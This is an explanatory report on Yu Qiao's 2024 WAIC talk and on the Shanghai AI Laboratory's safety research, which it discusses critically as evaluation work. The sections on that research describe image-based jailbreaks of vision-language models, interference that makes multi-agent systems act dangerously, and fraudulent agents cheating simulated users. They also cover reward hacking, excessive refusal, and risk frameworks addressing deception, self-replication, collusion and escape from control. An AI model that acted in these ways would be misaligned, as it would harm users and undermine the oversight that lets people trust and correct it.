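# Yu Qiao's public talks on trustworthy large models

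## Yu Qiao, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the meaning of "trustworthy"

Yu Qiao (乔宇, or Qiao Yu in Chinese order) is a computer-vision researcher and a leading scientist at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that builds large AI models and tests their safety. Qiao has spoken in public about how to make such models trustworthy, including at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2024. "Large model" (大模型) is the usual Chinese term for a big general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot. "Trustworthy" (可信) describes a model that people have good reason to rely on. Qiao is a senior member of an institute with a stake in the matter and uses terms that translate only roughly into English, which affects how much a listener can read into the talks.

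### From computer vision to large models

Qiao studied at Chongqing University and received a doctorate from the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo in 2006. The entry *Yu Qiao 0001* in the computer science bibliography dblp also lists a period at the University of Tokyo, and LabIndex's *Yu Qiao*, an undated third-party profile, adds a postdoctoral year at the Multimedia Laboratory of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Qiao then became a professor and director at the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and founded a satellite of the Hong Kong laboratory there.

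Qiao was an established builder of AI systems before turning to safety, and all of that earlier work was in computer vision, the attempt to get computers to interpret images and video. Computer vision is more closely related to large models than it may seem, because many of them, called vision-language models, now take images as well as text as input. This background probably explains why Qiao's 2024 talk covered the safety of vision-language models in particular.

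Qiao's current post is a little less certain than the career history. Concordia AI (2024), a social enterprise that works on AI safety, organised the forum where Qiao spoke that July and gave Qiao's title as "Leading Scientist and Assistant Director". LabIndex lists "Lead Scientist" and no assistant directorship. Zeng, Wang and colleagues place Qiao at the laboratory without a title in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a World Internet Conference report that cites documents from as late as September 2025. The affiliation is therefore well supported into late 2025, but the assistant directorship rests on Concordia AI's 2024 account alone, and Qiao may no longer hold it.

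### A laboratory that builds models and tests them

The laboratory opened in July 2020, during that year's WAIC. Its researchers produce the InternLM family of language models and the InternVL family of vision-language models. *Profile*, by the German China research institute MERICS, classes the laboratory as one of China's "New R&D Institutes", which are state-backed, well-resourced and able to attract strong researchers. In *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文*, an interview with the laboratory's director, Fan Jialai and Jiang Haixiao (范 and 江, 2026) call it a national-level strategic scientific force.

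That director is Zhou Bowen, who earlier held senior research posts at IBM and the retailer JD.com. MERICS dates Zhou's leadership from July 2024, while Tsinghua University's *Bowen Zhou*, a staff page, gives 1 April 2024. The dates are compatible if Zhou took the job in April and first spoke publicly as director in July at WAIC, where MERICS places the inaugural speech. Zhou still held the post in September 2026.

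The state-founded laboratory mainly aims to support the Chinese AI industry and contribute technical breakthroughs, and safety is not its stated focus, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a late-2024 survey of Chinese bodies whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes. The survey still ranks it among the most promising Chinese counterparts because of its testing platform and safety benchmarks.

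The safety side has grown since. In July 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, Shanghai city bureaus set up a separate AI Safety and Governance Laboratory, which pairs the Shanghai AI Laboratory's governance researchers with a city centre for testing and certifying information security. A year later, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes its three tiers of risk, divided by "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable danger. The laboratory's staff then tested leading models in seven risk areas and published the results as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), under the safety brand SafeWork.

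Some people at the laboratory build models, others examine models, and others help write the rules for examining them. A car maker that also ran the national crash tests would be in a similar position. One advantage is that people who train models can inspect a model's internals, try a fix and check whether it works, which outside examiners with access only to the finished product often cannot do.

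The disadvantage is a conflict of interest. If the laboratory's tests miss a fault, its own models benefit along with everyone else's. A scientist there who calls for more safety testing is also calling for more of something the laboratory supplies, and is unlikely to tell a public audience that it should stop building large models. The same conflict is obvious when private developers test their own products, but public funding makes it easier to overlook. A remark that suits the laboratory may still be sincere, but an admission against its interest, such as that its tests are inadequate, deserves more weight.

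### Terms that recur in the talks

A large model learns from an enormous amount of data and can do many tasks, such as drafting a letter of complaint, solving a homework problem and describing a holiday photograph. This breadth is a good part of the safety problem, since nobody can list in advance everything people will ask it to do.

Alignment means making a model act as its developers and users intend. For example, an AI assistant asked to tidy a folder of family photographs is badly aligned if it deletes half of them to reduce clutter instead of sorting them by date. "Value alignment" is the more ambitious aim of making a model respect stated human values, though the term doesn't specify who states them.

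A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a departure time for a train that does not exist. In the WAIC speech *物理智能的使命，是把人还给人*, Fudan University professor Su Hao (苏, 2026) attributed hallucinations to the way language models learn. Su argued that language is only a projection of the world. A model can write fluently that a dropped cup will break without having felt the weight of a cup, and because nothing ties its knowledge to reality, it cannot tell when it is wrong. Su works on AI that acts in the physical world and was arguing for that approach, so this explanation is one side of an ongoing debate, but it does show why hallucinations sound as confident as true answers.

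A person misuses a model when they deliberately use it to cause harm. For example, a fraudster might have a chatbot write a convincing message asking for money, supposedly from the victim's daughter. The model may be working as designed, so fixing hallucination wouldn't prevent the fraud and might help the fraudster.

A safety evaluation uses set questions or tasks to measure how often a model behaves unsafely. For example, an examiner might send a chatbot a thousand requests for help with fraud and count how many it fulfils. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* distinguishes between testing whether a model has a dangerous capability and testing whether it has a propensity to use it. A chatbot that could write a fraudster's message but reliably refuses has the capability without the propensity. The distinction matters because a refusal can fail, for instance when someone words the request more cleverly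 than the examiner did.

### What 可信 and 安全 cover

The Chinese word 可信 (*kěxìn*) means roughly "can be believed", but speakers use it for quite different qualities. The Beijing news site Qianlong made it central to 千龙网's *可信能力将成为AI下一个“决胜点”* (2026), a report on a scientists' forum where concerns included algorithmic bias, data security, hallucination, misuse and the widening gap between those who have AI and those who do not. At WAIC in July 2026, the entrepreneur Lin Xiuchun used "trustworthy AI" much more narrowly, to refer to privacy. In 人民网's *当AI成为“伙伴”，如何守住数据安全底线？* (2026), a report from People's Daily Online, Lin explains a product that encrypts a user's files before they leave the device, so that the model computes on data that neither hackers nor the vendor can read. A model could be trustworthy in this sense and still hallucinate frequently.

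Zhou also uses a related word, 可信赖 ("dependable"), in *“AGI4S六问”之再思考* (周, 2026), a speech on AI and scientific discovery, to describe the foundation AI needs if scientists are to build on it. "Trustworthy" is a fair translation in all of these cases, but the English word leans towards a person's honesty and good character, whereas Chinese engineers apply 可信 just as readily to hardware and data. A talk on "trustworthy large models" may be about any of these problems, and only the examples in the talk can show which.

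The translation of 安全 (*ānquán*) matters more, because the word covers both "safety" (no accidental harm) and "security" (protection from attackers), and a translator has to pick one or write both. Qiao's 2024 talk, for example, mentioned the Cyber Security Association of China's draft standard for "generative AI safety evaluations". The "Security" in the association's name and the "safety" in the standard's are the same Chinese word.

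The word also has a political side. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that the Communist Party's calls for safe or secure, reliable and controllable AI historically referred mainly to national security and sovereign control over the technology. Alex Colville of the China Media Project found the same concern in technical standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025. The standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and guard against 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. One of the drafting bodies also helped write a set of sample questions, some of which concern the democratisation of Taiwan. Colville argues that Western observers who see Chinese firms commit to "AI safety" assume too quickly that everyone means the same thing by it.

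Sheehan and Scott Singer, also of Carnegie, have argued that the meanings are converging, and that official and corporate documents now cover catastrophic risks that worry researchers abroad. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they sound, because the same Chinese test can include both kinds of item. FlagEval, a testing platform from a Beijing institute, checks whether a model "maliciously slanders the CCP" and also whether it will help with a cyberattack. Colville's evidence concerns what the state demands of any model offered to the public, presumably including the Shanghai laboratory's. It does not settle what a particular scientist means by the word. The only guide to that is the list of harms the scientist names, and an English summary that uses "safety" may have left out part of the list.

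### A conference for officials as well as researchers

WAIC has taken place in Shanghai every year since 2018, nearly always in July. The Shanghai city government runs it with central government departments and two national scientific bodies, the China Association for Science and Technology and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It is part policy summit and part trade fair, and it drew about 300,000 people in 2024. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) calls it China's flagship AI event, with "strong political backing".

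More senior leaders have backed the conference over time. Premier Li Qiang opened the 2024 conference, where Qiao spoke, and according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* the government held a ministerial roundtable of more than thirty countries there. In 2026 Xi Jinping gave the opening speech in person, as Jiang Tianjiao (江, 2026) recounts in *WAICO落地后，推动全球南方人工智能合作还需打通三个堵点*. That year's conference brought together more than 1,400 invited guests and 1,100 companies.

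This larger event includes specialist safety forums. The July 2026 forum gathered more than twenty experts and decision-makers, according to 新浪科技's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026). At the 2024 forum, a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government spoke first, followed by a mix of professors, foreign policy specialists and heads of testing bodies. Su's 2026 speech begins by greeting the "respected leaders" in the hall, then the other guests.

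A scientist speaking at WAIC is addressing people who fund laboratories, write standards and buy models. The scientist would probably talk more about the institute's projects and cooperation, and less about unsolved technical failures, than at a research workshop. It is therefore more telling when a speaker at WAIC does dwell on what nobody yet knows how to do.

### How far each kind of evidence reaches

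The best evidence of what Qiao said is a recording. Concordia AI filmed the speeches at the 2024 forum and posted them on its YouTube channel. A recording preserves the Chinese wording, the order of the points and the emphasis, but it is still of a prepared talk that Qiao gave largely to present the laboratory's work. A full published text, such as that of Zhou's September 2026 speech, is nearly as good, though it may have been tidied.

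Concordia AI, an organiser of the forum, published a summary in English that gives Qiao's talk only three sentences and the roundtable that followed two. Concordia AI chose what to keep, and since it later became the laboratory's partner on the risk framework, it had little reason to look for awkward moments. The two roundtable sentences may still be more revealing, because an answer in open discussion is closer to a personal opinion, while the three on the talk mostly describe the laboratory's work.

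Some press reports quote speakers at length, but many attribute views only to a group. Qianlong, for example, attributes its list of worries to "scientists and industry representatives" together, so readers can't tell who raised any of them.

Many scientific papers carry Yu Qiao's name, but they are weaker evidence of Qiao's opinions than they look. Some may be by someone else, since dblp lists at least four other researchers called Yu Qiao. One of them specializes in image processing and pattern recognition at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in the same city and nearly the same field. A senior scientist at a large laboratory is also named as an author on far more papers than one person could write, and LabIndex lists about 131,000 citations for Qiao. Qiao's name on a paper shows a willingness to stand behind the work, but not who wrote the introduction's paragraph on risk.

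Being listed as a contributor is even weaker evidence of Qiao's own views. The World Internet Conference report, which calls for a global safety framework centred on the United Nations, lists him among dozens of experts who belonged to the programme or "provided contents or comments". A separate writing group, which did not include Qiao, drafted the text.

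## What Qiao said about the risks of large models from 2023 onward

Qiao's known public remarks on the risks of large models all date from 5 July 2024, when Qiao gave a short talk and joined a roundtable at the Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum, part of that year's WAIC. No account of a talk by Qiao on the subject in 2023, 2025 or 2026 has come to light. This is only weak evidence that Qiao gave none, because WAIC 2025 alone had more than a hundred smaller forums, by Concordia AI's count, and talks at such forums can easily go unreported.

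Anyone tracing how Qiao's view changed therefore has only one point of reference. The only texts from the years before and after it are by the laboratory, its director and various committees, and they show what people around Qiao were worried about.

### WAIC 2023: invented experts and forged bank statements

WAIC opened in July 2023, just over seven months after ChatGPT's release, with more than thirty large models on show. Hallucination was the most obvious fault of such models. Chen Bing (陈冰, 2023), in the *Xinmin Weekly* article *当AI沾染人类恶习之后*, begins with a chatbot that was asked whether Lu Xun and Zhou Shuren were the same person. Lu Xun was Zhou's pen name, but the chatbot described two different writers and praised the style of each. Shi Yong, a data scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave ChatGPT some poems that Shi had written, and it credited them to Lu Xun and the Tang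 dynasty poet Wang Zhihuan. A reporter who asked for specialists in a field received eight names at eight universities, then contacted the universities and found that none of the eight existed.

At that conference, the Shanghai AI Laboratory joined Wuhan University, the payments company Ant Group and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated think tank, in a proposal to promote trustworthy AI, according to SHINE's *Experts call for ethically responsible AI solutions* (2023). The four also wanted to raise awareness of data governance, privacy and ethics. Other exhibitors used the same terms to describe tools that detect doctored photographs and forged bank statements. The article does not mention weapons or loss of control.

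Neither Chen nor SHINE mentions Qiao, so these concerns can't be assumed to be Qiao's. They do show what "trustworthy" meant at WAIC that summer, and that the laboratory had publicly associated itself with the term.

### The talk of 5 July 2024

The forum had four sessions, on safety research, testing, guidance for policymakers and international cooperation. Qiao spoke third in the testing session, after Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The host, Concordia AI (2024), gives no title for the talk and describes it as an introduction to the laboratory's work on safety evaluations. From that work, Qiao highlighted research on multi-agent alignment and the building of test sets for vision-language models.

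The second of these risks is that a model taught to refuse dangerous requests in text may not refuse the same requests in a picture. For example, a model might decline to explain how to break into a neighbour's car when asked in text, but answer when shown a photograph of a handwritten note asking the same question. Chinese researchers were already studying this weakness. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, describes a study in which a Tsinghua University group and the company RealAI tested how well Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V withstood attacks through images.

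Multi-agent alignment usually concerns several AI agents (models that take actions, such as buying things or sending messages) working alongside one another. Two agents can each follow their instructions and still produce a bad result. For example, one that books flights and another that books hotels might each stay within a family's holiday budget but together exceed it. *The State of AI Safety in China* cites another Tsinghua institute, whose researchers argued that agents must fit human intentions, the changing environment and their own limits of time and money all at once. Multi-agent alignment can also mean using a group of agents to train a better-behaved model, and Concordia AI does not say which Qiao meant.

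Concordia AI mentions alignment as something the laboratory studies, which implies a rather general worry. Concordia AI does not report that Qiao named hallucination or misuse, described a way people might lose control of a model, or gave an example of a misaligned model and the harm it did.

The programme may largely explain why the summary of Qiao's talk has no list of harms. Four people from the laboratory spoke that day, in different sessions. Shao Jing, the head of its large-model safety team, said in the research roundtable that risks would intensify in particular fields, such as science. Wang Yingchun, from its governance centre, explained the AI-45° law, the laboratory's principle that safety should rise in step with capability. Zhou Bowen, the director, closed the forum with a warning about systemic risks to society, malicious use and possible loss of control. Since Zhou covered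 the large dangers, Qiao was presumably there to talk about tests. The missing list is therefore weak evidence of which harms Qiao takes seriously. Concordia AI's recording could show whether the talk included examples that the summary left out.

### The evaluation standard

Qiao also said that the laboratory belonged to a group drafting a standard on the "process and rules for generative AI safety evaluations". The group worked under the Cyber Security Association of China, which China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, oversees. In October 2023 the association set up an expert committee on AI safety and security, led by the deputy director of the national computer emergency response centre, which also answers to the regulator.

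By May 2024 the committee had released a collection of Chinese text for training models and carried out some evaluations, but had not specified what they covered. *The State of AI Safety in China* predicted that it would concentrate on cybersecurity and "content security", which largely concerns whether a model's output is acceptable under Chinese rules. The prediction was cautious because the association had published few details.

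A national standard from February 2024, for example, requires developers to check at least 4,000 samples of their training data, and 96 per cent of those samples must comply. It also mentions deception, self-replication and help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons as long-term risks, but sets no concrete measures for any of them. If the association's draft followed the same pattern, it would have set precise rules on forbidden content but only vague ones on catastrophic risks.

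A standard on process could still be useful whatever it covers. Two laboratories that test the same model with differently worded questions can get different failure rates, and a buyer cannot tell which to believe. Qiao's support for common rules is good evidence that Qiao wanted orderly testing, but much weaker evidence of which dangers Qiao wanted the tests to catch, because the regulator's priorities would have shaped the list of dangers.

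### The roundtable

Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, then moderated a discussion in which Xiong Deyi of Tianjin University and Ruimin He, Singapore's chief AI officer, joined the three speakers. Qiao came closest to a personal judgement on risk in this discussion. According to Concordia AI, he believed that "our understanding of large model risks remains limited" and called for more rigorous methods and tools for assessing them.

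Concordia AI cites Qiao's remark as an example of the participants' shared view that existing evaluations were ad hoc and not good enough. The remark still deserves some weight because Qiao had just presented the laboratory's evaluations to the same audience, though it was also an argument for more of the work the laboratory does.

Qiao's word "understanding" matters because limited understanding is a worse problem than a shortage of tests alone. More tests can be written, but examiners can only write questions about failures they have thought of. A surveyor in the 1930s could carefully inspect the roof, drains and wiring of a house full of asbestos and still pass it. A model that passes every available test may likewise have failures that nobody has thought to test for, and a higher score on those tests would not reveal them.

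The laboratory's own practice gave some support to the complaint. *The State of AI Safety in China* notes that the laboratory's technical report on InternLM2, then a recent language model, compared it with other models mainly on performance and not on safety benchmarks. The technical report also claimed that a new training method reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly, but it didn't explain how the reduction was measured. The laboratory did publish safety benchmarks in the same period. It is not known whether Qiao had any of this in mind.

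Besides better assessment, Qiao called for more international cooperation, as did Meserole. Meserole wanted a "shared vocabulary" so that terms such as "red-teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) would have the same definition everywhere. Concordia AI doesn't report any such detail from Qiao, or any proposal from Qiao to license large models or slow their development.

### Other people's texts in 2025 and 2026

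The laboratory was much more explicit a year later. The risk framework it released with Concordia AI at WAIC in July 2025 covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, manipulation of people, AI research that runs without human control, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. Safety was also more prominent at the conference. Concordia AI counted sixteen forums on AI safety and governance, only one more than in 2024, but for the first time one of the main sessions was explicitly about safety.

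Some of the laboratory's research scientists went further and signed the "Shanghai Consensus", a statement from a meeting of Chinese and foreign experts just before the conference. Its signatories warn that future systems may deceive people and escape their control. Concordia AI doesn't name the laboratory's signatories, so the statement can't be attributed to Qiao.

Qiao is listed as a contributor to, but not a drafter of, one text from that year, the World Internet Conference report on a global framework for AI safety. According to China Daily (2025), the conference's AI committee released the report on 8 November at the conference's summit in Wuzhen, where it was presented by the project's two leaders, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge.

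The report's account of risk is broader than anything on record from Qiao. It covers technical weaknesses, such as models that people cannot interpret and that attackers can easily fool, as well as failures that could spread through energy, transport and finance, and deliberate abuse. Zeng and colleagues say that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. These figures come from a monitor that the OECD compiles from news reports, so some of the rise may reflect journalists' growing interest in AI. The report also cites 11,079 cyber incidents that the European Union's cybersecurity agency recorded in a single year, but that figure covers attacks in general, most of which may not have involved AI.

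The same chapter criticises export controls and technological blockades as a zero-sum approach that makes countries less willing to cooperate on safety. Qiao may agree with this familiar Chinese government position, or may have contributed only on other subjects, such as testing. The only clear overlap with Qiao's 2024 remarks is the call for international cooperation, and the report's plan for a UN-centred system is far more specific than anything Concordia AI attributes to Qiao.

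By July 2026, agents had become a major topic at WAIC. A forum on frontier AI and agent safety had "agent loss of control" and the emergency response to it as one of its three themes, according to 新浪科技, which named none of the speakers. In an interview at the same conference, Zhou Bowen told Fan and Jiang that AI poses two kinds of risk. As a tool, it can attack computer networks, though it can also repair them. As something that thinks, it resembles a tiger cub, charming when small but capable of turning on people once grown. Zhou is the laboratory's director and sets its public line, but his comparison is not evidence of what Qiao believes.

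### Has the emphasis moved?

The laboratory and WAIC partly shifted their focus from chatbots that made things up in 2023, to systematic testing in 2024, to agents and catastrophe in 2025 and 2026. Very little of this shift can be shown for Qiao.

The summary of Qiao's talk does not mention faulty answers, a prominent topic at WAIC in 2023. Nothing shows that Qiao had raised them before, so the omission does not show that Qiao had dropped the concern. Other Chinese scientists were still interested in the problem, since hallucination was on the list of worries at the Beijing forum that Qianlong reported on in 2026.

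Qiao's own words support an emphasis on testing, since the talk was about evaluations and the roundtable remark was about their limits. Without an earlier talk for comparison, though, it is unclear whether Qiao turned to testing in 2024 or an organiser simply put Qiao in the testing session that year.

Qiao mentioned multi-agent alignment, or getting several agents to behave well together, in 2024. This was before the laboratory listed collusion among its severe risks and two years before the WAIC forum on agents. It was fairly early for these events, although *The State of AI Safety in China* shows other Chinese groups publishing on the subject by that spring. Planning for an emergency in which an agent escapes control came later and appears only in other people's work.

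Qiao has no reported remarks on catastrophic risk from 2024 or 2025, though the laboratory was already addressing severe risks before 2025. By May 2024 it had a benchmark called SALAD-Bench, with more than 200 questions on dangers that included biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. Zhou spoke about loss of control that July, at most a few hours after Qiao's talk. The 2025 framework changed how the laboratory deals with such dangers by adding thresholds and a procedure for managing them.

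## The research programme behind the talks: testing and aligning models

Qiao's July 2024 talk only outlined the laboratory's safety evaluations, so the papers are a better guide to what the work involved. Four of them, from November 2023 to February 2024, list a Yu Qiao at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which rules out researchers elsewhere with the same name. Qiao is listed last or second to last on each, where computer scientists usually put the senior people who supervised a project. The methods are still of interest, though the scores are out of date because newer models have replaced the ones tested.

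### One question in two formats

According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #5*, Wang Yingchun, deputy head of the laboratory's governance research centre, and Qiao led the group behind the earliest of the papers to address alignment directly. The newsletter calls Qiao "assistant to the director", probably a different translation of the "Assistant Director" title that Concordia AI used in 2024. In that study, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Fake Alignment*, asked whether a model that answers open safety questions well can also pick out the safe answer in a multiple-choice test. (The first Wang is Yixu Wang, then an intern at the laboratory.)

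The research started from existing results in which models averaged about 95 per cent on common open-ended safety tests but only 78 per cent on multiple-choice ones. This was odd because people usually find multiple choice easier, since the right answer is on the page.

The proposed explanation is that a model picks up broad skills from its initial training, while the later safety training covers a much narrower range of situations. The model may memorise the wording of safe answers ("I'm sorry, but...") without learning what makes an answer safe. Wang and colleagues call this fake alignment, though the term doesn't imply that the model is deceiving anyone.

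To test the idea, the researchers wrote questions on fairness, harm to individuals, legality, privacy and civic virtue, each in an open and a multiple-choice format. One asks the model to insult millennials. In the open format, GPT-4 judges whether the model's reply is safe. In the multiple-choice format, the model is given a polite refusal and a string of insults and has to choose the better answer. The researchers repeated each multiple-choice question with the options in a different order and counted it as passed only if the model chose the safe answer every time. They also gave the models 100 science questions in both formats to check that they could handle multiple choice at all.

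On the science questions, the 14 models averaged 76 per cent in multiple choice and 82 per cent in the open format, a fairly small gap. On the safety questions, every model scored at least 85 per cent in the open format, but multiple-choice scores ranged from 96 per cent for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 11 per cent for MOSS-SFT. Baichuan2-13B answered every open safety question safely but passed only 45 per cent of the multiple-choice ones. The laboratory's InternLM-20B scored 96 per cent in the open format and 69 per cent in multiple choice.

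The percentages imply only 75 safety questions, so small differences between models mean little, though a 50-point gap is unlikely to be chance. The pass rule is a bigger concern because, with two options in two orders, a model that guessed at random would pass about a quarter of the time, and one that always chose the first option would never pass. Three of the models scored below 25 per cent, so they may have been choosing by position. Wang and colleagues mention swapping the options only for the safety questions, so the science questions may have been an easier test and a less reliable control.

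### The two consistency scores

The study reduces the comparison to two numbers. For question *i*, let *o<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the model is safe in the open format and 0 if not, and let *m<sub>i</sub>* be the same for multiple choice. Let *A* be the set of questions on which the two are equal, and |*A*| the number of questions in it. Over *n* questions, the Consistency Score (CS) and the Consistent Safety Score (CSS) are:

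$$CS = \frac{|A|}{n}$$

$$CSS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in A}\frac{o_i+m_i}{2}$$

CS is the share of questions on which the two formats give the same verdict, whether safe or unsafe. CSS is the share on which both verdicts are safe.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is safe on 90 in the open format, on 60 in multiple choice and on 55 in both:

| | Safe in multiple choice | Unsafe in multiple choice | Total |
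|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in open format | 55 | 35 | 90 |
| Unsafe in open format | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The two formats give the same result on 60 questions, 55 safe in both and 5 unsafe in both, so CS is 60 per cent. It matches the multiple-choice total only by coincidence. CSS is 55 per cent, whereas a tester who used only open questions would have reported 90 per cent.

Both numbers are necessary, because a model that was unsafe every time in both formats would have a perfect CS and a CSS of zero. CSS is also a harsh measure, since it can never exceed the lower of the two format scores. For a model with a perfect open score, such as Baichuan2-13B, CSS equals the multiple-choice score, so any flaw in the multiple-choice test also affects CSS.

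Wang and colleagues then tried to change the result with further training. Two models trained on the safe answers to the open questions both reached 100 per cent in the open format, but in multiple choice one gained only 12 points and the other lost 4. Next they trained five models on multiple-choice examples they built from a separate public collection of more than 900 questions. CSS rose to roughly 80 per cent or more, and one model gained 69 points.

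That is a large improvement, but the models may just have learned a second test format. They still chose well when the researchers reworded the instructions, although that test was also multiple choice. The researchers left other formats, such as translated questions, for later work.

### A much larger test

Three months later, *SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a safety test designed to be broader and harder than earlier ones. Models were scoring about 99 per cent on some older question sets, which left little room to tell them apart. The new test has about 21,000 basic questions in 66 categories, grouped into 16 tasks and 6 domains, and covers topics such as toxic language, misinformation, malicious use and risky finance. It also includes 5,000 harder versions of the basic questions, 4,000 multiple-choice questions and 200 questions for studying attacks on models.

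There were too many answers to mark by hand, so the group trained a language model, MD-Judge, to mark them. On the basic questions, its F1 score, which penalises both missed dangers and false alarms, was 0.82, compared with 0.79 for GPT-4. On an outside test, GPT-4 was very slightly more accurate.

The main measure is the share of safe answers. Claude 2 did best of 36 models, with 99.8 per cent on the basic questions and 88 per cent on the harder ones. GPT-4 fell from 93 to 80 per cent, and Gemini from 88 to 20. The laboratory's InternLM2-20B fell from 98 to 30, so a high score on the basic questions did not guarantee a high score on the harder ones. Li and colleagues picked the 5,000 harder questions from about 240,000 candidates because models had done worst on them, so Gemini's score doesn't mean that it gave unsafe answers to four in five ordinary dangerous requests.

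The multiple-choice results complicate the earlier study. InternLM-20B scored 69 per cent in that study but 4 per cent in this one. The new questions had more options and sometimes asked for the unsafe ones, and Li and colleagues attribute the low score to the model's weak grasp of instructions. Anthropic's Claude refused to answer 62 per cent of the multiple-choice questions and scored only 22 per cent overall. Confusion about instructions and excessive caution are not fake alignment, so although a gap between formats is a good reason to distrust the higher score, finding the cause of the gap takes further work.

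### Old questions and leaked answers

A fixed set of test questions can go out of date as new dangers appear. It can also leak into training data, and a high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. The first training experiment in *Fake Alignment* demonstrates this on a small scale. Two models trained on the safe answers got full marks on the open-ended questions but still did badly on multiple choice.

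Li and colleagues acknowledge that their categories may become outdated and suggest updating them and the questions regularly. They offer less protection against test questions leaking into training data. They took many of their basic questions from existing public collections, which developers may already have used for training, and then published their own data, although they restrict access to the sensitive material. Wang and colleagues wrote their safety questions by hand and kept them separate from the training examples. This protects their own experiment, but not later tests that reuse the published questions.

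Changing the format is probably the more useful defence. It takes much less work than writing thousands of new questions, and a model that has memorised one version can still fail the other, at least until the other is public too.

### Pictures

*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models that refuse a dangerous request in text also refuse it when it comes with a relevant picture. The researchers wrote 1,680 questions across 13 scenarios and made three images for each question, giving 5,040 question-image pairs. They tested 12 vision-language models, mainly measuring the attack success rate, which is the share of requests that draw an unsafe answer.

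For the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, then a leading open model, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 41 per cent with text alone to 72 per cent with the most effective images. The scenarios come from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, and five of them concern politics or professional advice, where a political opinion or health advice without a disclaimer counts as unsafe. The model nearly always failed those five even without an image, so images could hardly raise the rate there. In the other eight scenarios, which include fraud and physical harm, the average rose from about 11 to 56 per cent, a larger increase than in the overall figures.

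The researchers also counted outright refusals, because some models appeared safe only through incompetence. Asked for harmful advice about a picture, such a model might just describe the picture. None of the 12 models combined a low attack success rate with a high refusal rate. Choosing a model by its safety score can therefore be misleading, since an incompetent model could become more dangerous as its abilities improve.

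A short instruction to refuse harmful requests cut the rate at which LLaVA-1.5 complied with them from 77 to 16 per cent on a smaller set of 168 questions. The instruction helped less with models that were poor at following instructions.

### Groups of agents

*PsySafe* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies four systems in which several agents work on a task together. It uses 200 harmless tasks and 659 dangerous ones, and measures danger in two ways. The process danger rate is the share of tasks in which any agent does something dangerous at any point, even if it then corrects itself. The joint danger rate is the share in which every agent does so in the same round. If one agent drafts a scam email and another refuses to send it, the task counts toward only the process danger rate.

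When the researchers deliberately interfered with the agents, the process rate on dangerous tasks rose above 80 per cent in all four systems. The joint rate varied far more, from 14 to 74 per cent in the first round. In the two systems that ran for three rounds, the joint rate on these tasks fell in each later round. Zhang and colleagues think the build-up of dangerous material in the conversation triggered the models' own safeguards.

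They also gave the agents a 12-item questionnaire, adapted from a psychological test of unpleasant personality traits in people. Agents with worse scores tended to behave more dangerously. This correlation may not be very informative, because the interference was meant to change the agents' character and the scores may only have reflected that change. The researchers accept that the method is immature and that some agents with safe scores still behaved dangerously.

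The scores were still useful for defence. A "doctor" agent rewrote the instructions of any agent with a bad score until the score improved, which cut the process rate on a smaller set of dangerous tasks from 98 to 26 per cent. A "police" agent that criticised the other agents' output made joint danger rarer but left the process rate at 98 per cent.

The topics Qiao highlighted in July 2024 included test sets for vision-language models, which MM-SafetyBench fits, and multi-agent alignment, which PsySafe fits. These matches are inferences, because Concordia AI's summary of the talk names no papers, and only the recording could show whether Qiao did. SALAD-Bench fits safety evaluation in general. *Fake Alignment* is closest to Qiao's roundtable remark that understanding of large-model risks remains limited, because it describes a specific way that a good score can be wrong.

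### The 2025 risk framework and its successor

The laboratory's later work is larger in scale and covers more severe dangers. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, its staff applied the July 2025 framework written with Concordia AI. For each danger, they consider where people deploy a model, who or what poses the threat, and what the model can do. For example, a model that can find software faults is less dangerous on a sealed test machine than with an open internet connection.

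The answers determine the model's zone. A model in the green zone can be used routinely with monitoring, one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled use, and developers should suspend development or deployment of one in the red zone.

The staff tested 18 models, or 21 if models run both with and without step-by-step reasoning are counted twice. None reached the red zone. All were green for cyberattacks and for AI research that escapes human control, while most were yellow for persuasion and manipulation. Concordia AI tested for biological and chemical risks, where a yellow rating could not be ruled out for most models.

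The zones are approximate. In the report's summary, most models are in the green zone for self-replication (an agent copying itself to other machines), but according to the chapter on the subject, agents "currently occupy a yellow zone".

In one experiment on agents working together, the researchers put 10 fraudulent agents among 100 ordinary ones on a simulated social network. When DeepSeek-R1 ran the fraudsters, they cheated 41 of the 100 if they could coordinate and 17 if they had to work alone. The comparison shows how much coordination helped, but the figures don't predict how many people would be fooled, because a language model also played the victims.

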